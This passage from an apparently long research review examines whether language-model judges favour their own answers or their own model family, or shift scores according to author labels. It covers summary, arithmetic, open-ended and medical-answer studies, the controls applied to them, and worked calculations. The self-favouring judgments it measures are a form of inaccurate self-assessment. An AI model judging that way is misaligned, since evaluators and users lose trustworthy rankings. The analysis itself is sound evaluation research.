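The researchers repeated the labelling test on research proposals, a task closer to normal use. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges then scored 85 matched pairs on scales from 1 to 10. The "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 points, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206. It had no significant effect on expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.116.

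The label changes the overall score by about 2% of the scale's range, compared with about 7% for the story sets. That would rarely matter between a strong contestant and a weak one, but it could decide a close ranking. The lower feasibility scores also suggest that the label does more than make the judge generous. The judge may treat the proposal as bolder, and so as both more exciting and harder to carry out.

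Neither task had ground truth. People never scored the story sets, so the experiments can't show which label made the judges more accurate, only that one of the two scores must be wrong. Chae and colleagues also did not test problems with checkable answers, where a label should have less effect. Most evaluators never tell a judge that a piece of work is its own, but some programs routinely do so when they ask a model to review and improve its own draft.

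### The label and the text

Direct evidence supports the suspicion that judges mark down AI work. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 150 health questions with answers from human professionals and from GPT-4o. They showed each answer under two labels, one naming a human as the author and the other an AI. Eight models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated how far they trusted the answers on a five-point scale. All eight gave higher average ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Forty people who did the same task also gave higher ratings under the human label, averaging 3.80 compared with 3.67 under the AI label. When the researchers compared the answers by actual author, ignoring the labels, both the people and the models preferred GPT-4o's.

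The study's best-known claim is that judges attend to the label more than to the content. "Attention" has a technical meaning here. When a language model computes its next word, it gives each earlier token (a word or part of a word) a weight that controls how much that token contributes. Sun and colleagues read these weights from the last layer of six openly available models at the moment of rating. They added up the attention on the label and on the answer, and divided each total by the number of tokens:

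log ratio = log [(*A*_label / *T*_label) / (*A*_answer / *T*_answer)]

*A* is the total attention on a region and *T* is its length in tokens, so a positive value means the label received more attention per token. The value was positive for every model under both labels, and higher under the "human" label. Eye-tracking found a similar pattern in people, who looked more at the label when it was "human" and more at the answer when the label was "AI".

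The measurement divides attention by length, so it does not show that the models mostly ignored the answers. Suppose a label of 10 tokens receives 10% of the attention and an answer of 300 tokens receives 60%. The label then gets five times as much attention per token (1% against 0.2%), even though the answer gets six times as much in total.

In a control test, the researchers replaced the author label with the meaningless placeholder "[TAG]", which often drew more attention than either real label. If attention to the label raised trust, answers with the placeholder should have scored highest. Instead, their ratings were close to those under the human label, while ratings under the AI label were lower. This suggests that the word "AI" reduces trust more than the word "human" increases it. The rating results are therefore better evidence than the attention results. Sun and colleagues describe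 attention as accompanying the judgment, not as a proven cause of it.

The penalty does not appear in every study. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that attributing statements to a language model changed judges' agreement with them by less than one percentage point, and for one judge, o3-mini, agreement rose. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, some of which contained a fallacy. People gave the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled as human writing and 2.53 when they were labelled as AI writing. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

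Two of those models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also judges in the health study, so the task probably explains more of the difference than the choice of model. A judge can find a fallacy by reading the comment. But whether to trust medical advice depends partly on who gives it, and a judge that can't check the advice has more reason to rely on the label.

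## Do judges favour their own answers? The dispute over measurement

A judge may favour its own answers even when the prompt doesn't say which model wrote each one. Zheng and colleagues suspected this in 2023 but could not rule out other explanations. Several research groups have since tried to rule them out and reached very different results. Most of the disagreement is about what a judge's votes for itself should be compared with.

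### Recognising one's own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model wrote summaries of 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. The researchers showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a human. One test asked the model which summary was better, and another tested self-recognition by asking which one it had written. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to its own summary.

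GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Llama 2 could reliably tell its summaries only from human ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both models were right more than 90% of the time. Across the differently trained versions, the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them.

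Training can change several things at once, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as spotting the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These versions fell on the same line. The researchers take this as support for a causal link, though they say they haven't proved one. A common cause is still possible, because training for recognition also made the models' choices more confident, and that alone could push both averages further from 50%.

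It is also unclear how often models recognise their own work without such training. The newer models in Bai and colleagues' authorship test did no better than chance, but they had to choose among ten authors, which is harder than choosing between two texts.

A bigger gap in the summary experiment is that nobody measured which summaries were better. Panickssery and colleagues had only indirect evidence that the preference was excessive. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average score of 0.7 when comparing them with GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 when comparing them with GPT-4's. The two scores add up to 1.3, but the total would be 1 if the models' ratings agreed. In the experiment the totals exceeded 1, so at least one model in each pair rated its own summaries too highly by any common standard. But two judges with different criteria would produce the same pattern, since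 each presumably writes the kind of summary it rates highly.

### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a cause that doesn't require recognition. A judge may simply favour text that it finds predictable. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)]

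where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it builds them from tokens it considers likely.

The study used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two models' answers and a human vote. It grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judges and the voters chose the first answer. Four of the six judges in the main analysis reacted to perplexity more strongly than people did. For these four, the effect was about as large when neither answer was the judge's own. On this account, self-preference is a side effect of a general preference for familiar, low-perplexity text.

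GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference of the eight models in the study, but Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain its perplexities, so the perplexity explanation remains untested for GPT-4. They did measure its bias by comparing its choices with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases (1,852 of 1,960) when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% (118 of 278) when they preferred the other model's. They define the bias as the difference between these rates, which is 0.520.

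The figure of 0.52 can't be read as the size of GPT-4's favouritism, because the measure treats every human vote as correct and nobody knows how often the Arena voters were wrong. Suppose one model writes the better answer 90% of the time and voters get 10% of comparisons wrong. Voters would correctly prefer the rival in 9% of all comparisons (0.1 × 0.9) and wrongly prefer it in another 9% (0.9 × 0.1). A perfect judge would therefore agree with only half of the votes for the rival, but with almost 99% of the votes for the model. The measure would give this judge a "bias" of about 0.49, although it made no mistakes.

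In many cases there may not have been a right answer. One user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see physical objects and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

### When a judge should prefer itself

A model that writes the better answer nine times in ten should vote for itself nine times in ten. To separate deserved votes from undeserved ones, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and short programming tasks (MBPP+), which can be checked by running the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven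 models, including GPT-4o.

Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it. The Pearson correlation between the two abilities was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 in programming. The better models also voted for themselves more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. Much of a strong judge's apparent favouritism is therefore accurate judgment.

The researchers then looked only at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues call choosing one's own correct answer legitimate self-preference. But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the contestant's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The researchers call this harmful self-preference, and later work calls it illegitimate.

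These two percentages are compatible because one is a share of the judge's votes for itself and the other is a share of its mistakes. Suppose there are 100 such problems, of which the judge solves 95 and the contestant solves the other 5. The judge backs its own answer on 90 of the 95 and on 4 of the 5. Then 90 of its 94 votes for itself are correct (96%), but it has also backed 80% of its own mistakes.

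On mathematics and MMLU, the stronger models made fewer mistakes than the weaker ones, but when they were wrong, they tended to favour their own answers more often. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. The pattern was weaker for programming. Judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

### Asking outside judges

Most questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer to check against. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as "gold" judges. Its measure of bias, the DBG score, is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer minus the share in which the gold judges pick that answer.

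This changes the result for some judges. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so by their standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Qwen would seem to favour itself slightly if its judgments were compared only with Llama's, which gave Qwen 50.0% on the same answers.

The gold judges are also language models, so the researchers compared them with people on 100 requests. The gold judges gave the larger of two Llama models 66% of the wins and the human raters gave it 63%, but the two groups chose the same winner for only 74 of the requests. The gold verdicts are therefore much more reliable on average than for any single answer.

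The DBG scores fell sharply as models got larger. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself 41.7 points more than the gold judges did, while Qwen2.5-14B gave itself only 2.1 points more. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are fairer judges, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that larger models were more likely to back their own mistakes.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

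Both findings can be right, as a formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, makes clear. It uses three quantities:

- Acc is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer truly wins.
- LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is how often the judge backs its own answer when that answer wins.
- ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is how often the judge backs its own answer when that answer loses.

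(In the experiments, LSP and ILSP are averages of the probability that the judge gives to its own answer, so a hesitant vote counts for less than a firm one.) The judge's total support for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Its bias is that total minus the share it deserves, which is Acc. Rearranging gives

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is unearned credit, which the judge gives to its own losing answers. The second is unrecognised merit, the credit it fails to give its own winning answers.

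Suppose a judge deserves to win 60% of its comparisons, and picks its own answer in 90% of those and 40% of the rest. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Its bias is the difference, 0.10, which is the gap between the 70% of wins it gives itself and the 60% it deserves.

The two terms can also cancel. If the same judge chose its own answer on 80% of its wins and 30% of its losses, both terms would be 0.12 and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would be wrong in 24% of comparisons.

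A very weak model that truly wins 5% of comparisons and votes by tossing a coin would have a bias of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is close to the score of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The judge in the earlier example, which solved 95 of 100 problems, backed 80% of its own mistakes, but its overall bias was only −0.01 because it voted for itself 94 times and deserved 95. A high DBG score can therefore come from a weak model guessing at random, and a judge that usually votes for its own wrong answers can still score near zero.

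### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A high ILSP does not prove favouritism. It covers only questions where the judge's own answer lost, and a judge that failed a question is likely to have trouble marking anyone's answer to it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control in which they kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer. If the judge chooses this substitute just as often, authorship does not explain its votes for its own losing answers.

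In the worked example, the judge picks its own losing answers 40% of the time. If it picks other models' losing answers 35% of the time, self-preference accounts for only 5 of those 40 percentage points, or 0.02 of its 0.16 of unearned credit. The other 0.14 would have gone to another model's losing answers too.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including the summary experiment and the experiments of both Chen groups, but not that of Wataoka and colleagues. Their main table gives 54 results from 37,448 comparisons, each result for one judge on one set of questions. In the table below, a result counts as significant if the judge backed its own losing answers more often than the substitutes and the difference passed the usual 5% test.

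| Task | Results | Still significant | Zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Translation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| News summaries | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 28 | 21 |

If no judge favoured itself, about three of the 54 results would be significant by chance. Twenty-eight were, so some self-preference is real. But in 21 results, the judge backed other models' losing answers at least as often as its own. For example, on everyday requests, Qwen2.5-0.5B backed its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and other models' 50.0%, as would be expected from random choice.

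The control also changed which judges appeared to favour themselves most. In programming, Qwen2.5-72B backed its own failed code only 25.8% of the time, one of the lower rates among the 11 judges. After the control, it had the largest remaining self-preference, at 10.3 points.

### What the 89.6% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues describe the study's headline number, 89.6%, in several ways. In the abstract, they write that the problem they found could reduce "measurement error" by this amount. In the introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. In the conclusion, they report that only 10.4% of self-preference bias exceeds the control.

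The tables support a narrower claim, that the control reduced the rate at which judges backed their own losing answers by an average of 89.6% across the 50 results outside news summaries. This is the unweighted average of the reductions the researchers calculated for each result. On mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B's rate was 54.1%, and 20.0 points remained after the control, a reduction of 63%. Including the news summaries would raise the average to about 93.5%.

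About half of the results stayed significant, so the average reduction of 89.6% doesn't mean that 89.6% of the earlier findings disappeared. The average includes some reductions greater than 100%, where the judge backed the substitutes more often than its own answers. Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, for example, went from 18.7% to −12.6 points, a reduction of 167%. Such cases offset others in which a lot of self-preference remained. The average also gives every result the same weight, whether it rests on 20 questions or on more than 2,000.

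### Is the substitute a fair comparison?

The control depends on the two losing answers being equally bad, which is hard to guarantee. On a multiple-choice question, a judge that wrongly answered C would presumably also grade C as correct. If the substitute answer is B, the judge may reject it for not being C, regardless of who wrote it. The remaining gap could then come from the judge repeating its mistake.

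Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge. Eight of the 11 judges then showed no preference for their own version, or a slight preference against it, on average across mathematics, MMLU and programming. Three large models still favoured themselves: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The exact sizes are uncertain, because the comparison figures reported with this check do not fully match the main table. But a repeated mistake doesn't seem to explain why these three judges favoured themselves.

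For open-ended tasks, two losing answers can differ greatly in quality. This matters most for the news summaries, where the control reversed the original finding. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 backed other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own. However, the summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better even though they lost. Also, GPT-5.2 alone decided which summaries had lost. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 undervalues its own work, but it removes much of the reason to think that GPT-4 unfairly favoured its own summaries.

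The control also weakens the case for written reasoning as a remedy. In mathematics, after the control, Qwen2.5-14B showed no self-preference when it gave its verdict immediately, but 18.4 points when it reasoned first. On MMLU, reasoning removed the remaining self-preference of Qwen2.5-7B. Given these mixed results, an evaluator can't assume that reasoning first makes a judge fairer to its rivals.

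### Judges that can tell good from bad

The problem also extends beyond questions that the judge lost. In many comparisons neither answer is clearly better, so even a slight preference can decide the vote. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, using 20 models, most of them newer than those in the earlier experiments.

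The models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests, and two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their groupings matched this rule for 79.8% of pairs. That is reasonably good agreement, since the researchers had chosen close cases.

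Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders, and a vote counted only if the model chose the same answer both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs. To set a baseline, the researchers had each judge compare pairs of other models' answers. They picked one answer in each pair as the target in advance and counted how often the judge chose it both times. LongCat's baseline was 43.4%, and subtracting this from 74.1% gives a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points.

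Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three were close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, at the opposite end of the range from LongCat. These results fit the blind test by Chae and colleagues, which found no self-preference common to all judges.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could judge at all, using 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these thirteen, only three had a self-preference between −0.08 and 0.08. Four favoured other models' answers by more than that and six favoured their own:

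| Judge | Clear cases judged correctly | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 0.226 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81% | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 85% | 0.124 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 85% | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 0.090 |

LongCat was the most accurate of all 20 models on the clear cases but also had the largest bias, so a judge that passes an accuracy test on easy pairs can still be biased on close ones. Yang and colleagues call these six models "Machiavellian", which is a poor name because nothing in the experiment suggests that the models were acting strategically.

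Subtracting the baseline does not remove a judge's general preferences for a style or a length, although the researchers write that it does. By their definition, each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer serving once as the target. Whenever the judge's verdict is firm, one of the two entries counts as a win and the other doesn't. The baseline therefore always equals half the share of firm verdicts, whatever style the judge favours. It corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but not for a judge that favours long answers and also writes them.

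Some of the numbers also look unreliable. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has an overall score of 0.124, but one table lists its scores for the three main types of request, which make up 86% of requests, as 0.34, 0.47 and 0.54. These figures can't all be right. The scores at the two ends of the ranking are more secure. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.259 to 0.350 for LongCat and from −0.270 to −0.183 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

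The researchers prompted four of the most biased judges to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat.

### What survives the controls

The self-preference that remains is concentrated in certain models, and within a family it tends to grow with size. On MMLU, with other models' wrong answers as a control, the five Qwen2.5 judges favoured their own wrong answers by 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points, from smallest to largest. Llama-3.2-3B favoured other models' wrong answers, while Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own by 23.3 points. This supports the warning by Chen, Wei and colleagues that stronger models favour their own wrong answers, though the effect is much smaller than in their uncontrolled figures.

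The effect on a ranking is smaller still, because it applies only to comparisons that the judge should have lost. If a judge loses 20% of its comparisons and has 19 points of excess support for its own losing answers, it gains about 4 points in its overall win rate (0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038). That won't lift a poor model above a good one, but it could easily decide the order of two models that are close. Where the answers are equally good, nothing limits the effect in this way, and LongCat's preference would be worth far more. These figures come from particular models, almost all released before 2026, and they don't carry over automatically to their successors. (Measurements on newer judges, using medical answers, are the subject of the next section.)

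The cause is still unknown. These controls cannot distinguish a judge that recognises its own answer from one that merely prefers familiar text, because a judge's own answer is usually familiar to it. One experiment points towards style. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. However, rewriting can also change how hard the answers are to tell apart, which affects the DBG score, as the coin-tossing example showed. The two explanations make different predictions about other models' work. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favour rivals that write the way it does, most likely those from its own maker.

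## Eight models judge medical answers and consultations

Ansari and colleagues used two recent models from each of four families: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra; Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5; Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash; and Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B. All eight answered medical questions and played the doctor in simulated consultations, then judged the results, making 13,760 judgments in total. The experiments should reveal any tendency of judges to favour other models from their own maker.

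### Real questions and simulated patients

US physicians had put the 620 questions to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had published them as a test set in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. One question was what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass. Each model answered every question once, in the role of a specialist in the relevant field.

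Each judge saw all eight answers to a question together, in random order and without names. The prompt told it to act as an expert US physician and not to guess which model had written which answer. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then ranked the eight from best to worst. Ties were not allowed, and the ranking did not have to follow the scores. The eight judges did this for 620 questions, giving 4,960 judgments in total.

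The researchers took the consultation cases from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which adapted them from teaching materials. Medical schools hire actors to play such patients, but here Mistral Small 3.1, a model from outside the four families, played the patient in 200 cases. Each of the eight contestants played the doctor, and doctor and patient spoke four times each. The judges made 6,400 judgments ranking the full eight-turn consultations and versions cut off after two, four and six turns. Two smaller tests, one without scoring criteria and one with the models' names showing, account for the other 2,400.

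### Three measures

The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the place a judge gives its own answer with the place the other seven judges give that same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the outside judges − rank from the answer's author

If the outside judges rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 4.2 − 3 = 1.2. A positive number means the model ranked its own answer closer to first place than the outside judges did. Because everyone ranks the same text, a model does not get a high bias just by writing good answers.

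Answer Score Bias is the same comparison using scores. If a model gives its own answer 4.5 out of 5 and the outside judges give that answer 4.1, the bias is 0.4. The third measure, Own-Answer Win Rate, is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. It compares different texts, so a model that writes better answers should have a higher win rate.

The average Answer Rank Bias on the 620 questions was 1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. The largest possible value is 7. All eight judges had a positive bias:

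| Judge | Own answer's average place, by its author | Same answer, by outside judges | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
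| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The average places can be calculated from the other figures. A judge that ranks its own answer above a share *w* of its seven competitors places it at 1 + 7 × (1 − *w*) on average. For Opus, this is 1 + 7 × 0.006 = 1.04. Adding the bias of 0.97 gives the outside judges' average of about 2.0.

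The bias varied much less between medical specialties than between judges. It ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Why the measures disagree

Opus deserved most of the wins in its 99.4% win rate, because the outside judges also thought highly of its answers. The win rate alone would therefore overstate its bias by making it look like the most biased judge. Its Answer Rank Bias is only the fourth largest, but this doesn't show that Opus is a fairer judge than Sol, because its answers had less room to rise. Outside judges placed them at 2.0, so Opus could raise them by only one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. Sol could raise its answers by 3.7 places and raised them by 2.9.

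Some of Opus's bias also comes from its rivals. A ranking of eight answers has only eight places, so when Sol and Terra put their own answers near the top, they push Opus's down, which makes Opus seem more generous to itself by comparison. Across the whole group, the judges' own answers would average 4.5, the middle of the list, if no judge favoured itself. They averaged 3.43, so the judges moved their own answers up by about 1.07 places. The remaining 0.15 of the 1.22-place bias comes from judges pushing one another's answers down.

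Sol's result matters most in practice. The outside judges ranked its answers fifth of the eight models, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but an evaluator who used Sol as the only judge would rank it first, or second at worst. In the full panel, Sol's votes for itself lifted it only from fifth to fourth. Sol came first in 8.3% of all judgments and Gemini 3.7 Flash in only 1.3%, although Flash had the better average rank. Ansari and colleagues infer that Sol's answers varied more in quality, but Sol's votes for itself may also explain the difference. The 8.3% is about 410 first places, and Sol made 620 of the rankings, so it could have awarded all of those first places itself.

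Ansari and colleagues cite *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, as finding that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical research.

Raw scores can mislead when judges differ in strictness. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition. It probably marks everyone strictly. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, the model judges gave every model higher scores than physicians did. A Gemma 3 judge gave answers by Gemma 2, an older model in the same family, an average of 3.80, while physicians gave them 2.95, but this gap may not reflect family preference because the judges were lenient with all models.

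The Qwen models lost most of their comparisons, so a low win rate is weak evidence about whether they favour themselves. The larger one scored its own answers 0.64 points higher than the outside judges did, but still ranked them near the bottom because they were so much worse than the other models' answers.

### Preference or poor judgment?

A positive Answer Rank Bias can arise without favouritism, most clearly in the weakest models. The outside judges gave Qwen3.8-27B's answers an average rank of 7.0. A judge that ranks at random places every answer, including its own, at 4.5 on average. If Qwen agreed with the outside judges on 87% of the questions and ranked at random on the other 13%, its own answers would average 0.87 × 7.0 + 0.13 × 4.5 ≈ 6.7. That would account for its whole bias of 0.32 without any self-preference. For random ranking to explain the larger Qwen's bias, that model would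 have to rank at random on about a third of the questions, which is harder to believe.

Random ranking can't explain the results for the two GPT models. The outside judges ranked Sol's answers near the middle, so if Sol had ranked at random, its bias would have been about 0.2 at most, but it was 2.94. They ranked Terra's answers above the middle, so random ranking would have made Terra's bias negative.

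Answer Rank Bias compares how different judges rank the same answer, while the control that Roytburg and colleagues used keeps the same judge and replaces its losing answer with another model's. The two methods therefore rule out different explanations. Suppose Sol has learned the wrong dose of a drug. It may rank its own answer above a correct one, but it would probably do the same for another model's answer with the same wrong dose. Answer Rank Bias counts Sol's ranking of its own answer as self-preference, and the control would remove at least part of that effect.

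The control would therefore probably reduce some of the eight figures, and the Qwen results might disappear. It is unlikely to remove Sol's bias completely, because Sol can't have been lenient towards everyone. It placed its own answers at 1.7, so it had to place the other seven at 4.9 on average. But applying the control properly would require doctors to identify answers that are equally bad, and Ansari and colleagues had no such verdicts.

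### The other model from the same maker

Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher, on average, than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not directly show how judges treat the other model in the family.

The size of the family figure does suggest, though, that judges also favoured the related model's answers. If judges had favoured only their own answers, averaging in neutral verdicts from the related model would have cut the family figure to about 0.6, but it was slightly higher than the 1.22 for exact models. If both judges in a family count equally, the two averages imply that judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and the related model's answers about 1.2 places higher.

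Judges that favour familiar text would produce this result. Self-recognition explains it less well, unless models often mistake a related model's answer for their own. But models from one maker may also have learned similar standards for what a good medical answer should contain, and those standards could be right.

### Without criteria, and with names

The researchers tested whether judges favour their own answers because the five scoring criteria happen to reward the way the judges write. They had the judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone, and the average bias was 1.26 places, practically the same as before. The two sets of rankings agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time and on the top answer 87.1% of the time, but on the complete order only 16.1% of the time. Most of the changes were therefore among answers of similar quality.

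In the second test, the judges saw 200 questions, with each answer labeled with the true name of the model that wrote it. Their average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This seems to contradict the experiments in which Chae and colleagues raised a judge's scores by telling it that the work was its own.

The measure may partly explain the difference. Chae and colleagues compared the same judge's scores under different labels. Answer Rank Bias compares the author's ranking of its own answers with the outside judges' rankings, and in this test all of them saw the names. If the name Claude Opus 5 leads judges to rank its answers higher, the outside judges will move them up. Opus already ranks them first almost every time and can't move them any higher, so its bias falls. Opus's bias did fall, from 0.98 to 0.88, and this was the only individual judge's change that remained statistically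 significant after correction for multiple tests.

As with the blog posts, a judge may have been unable to identify which name was its own, because the prompt described the judge as a physician.

Ansari and colleagues also used only true names. A judge that already favours an answer for its style or content has little reason to change its verdict when it learns the author's name. False names, like those that Saraf and colleagues put on blog posts, can make the name conflict with the text. Nearly all of the bias was present when the judges saw no names, so the result shows that hiding names is not enough to remove the bias, but it doesn't show that names are harmless.

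### Consultations of different lengths

Self-preference was about half as large in the consultations as in the questions. The average bias was 0.57 places after two turns, 0.53 after four, 0.62 after six and 0.61 after eight. These differences could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.17), so there is no clear trend. The consultations differ from the questions in both format and subject matter, and the study cannot show which made the bias smaller.

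The average bias was stable, but the pattern differed between judges. Sol's bias rose from 0.77 places after two turns to 1.20 after eight, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.05 to 0.65. The bias was positive for all 32 combinations of judge and length, but three were too small to be significant: both Claude models after two turns and Qwen3.8-27B after eight.

The quality of the consultations changed much more than the bias did. Qwen3.5-122B ranked first of the eight models after two turns and last after eight turns. In its own rankings, its win rate against the others fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, so those rankings reflected at least some of the decline. Opus's win rate in its own rankings rose from 51.6% to 88.4%. A researcher who looked only at these win rates might conclude that longer conversations had made Qwen favour itself less and Opus favour itself more.

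The two-turn results deserve less weight because the judges saw only the doctor's opening and one reply from the patient. A good doctor may spend the opening on questions, and a judge can't yet tell whether the doctor will use the answers well. The shorter versions are also fragments of longer consultations, and a doctor who knew there was time for only one exchange might have behaved differently.

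A second study of conversations also found self-preference, but it had little effect on the ranking. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), seven models handled customers' complaints and four of them also served as judges. The researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how widely its scores varied, then compared each judge's scores with the average of the other three. Self-preference was 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet all four judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave GPT-5 the highest average score and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the second highest. The gaps between the best and worst models were much larger than the bias.

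### No doctor has settled the disagreement

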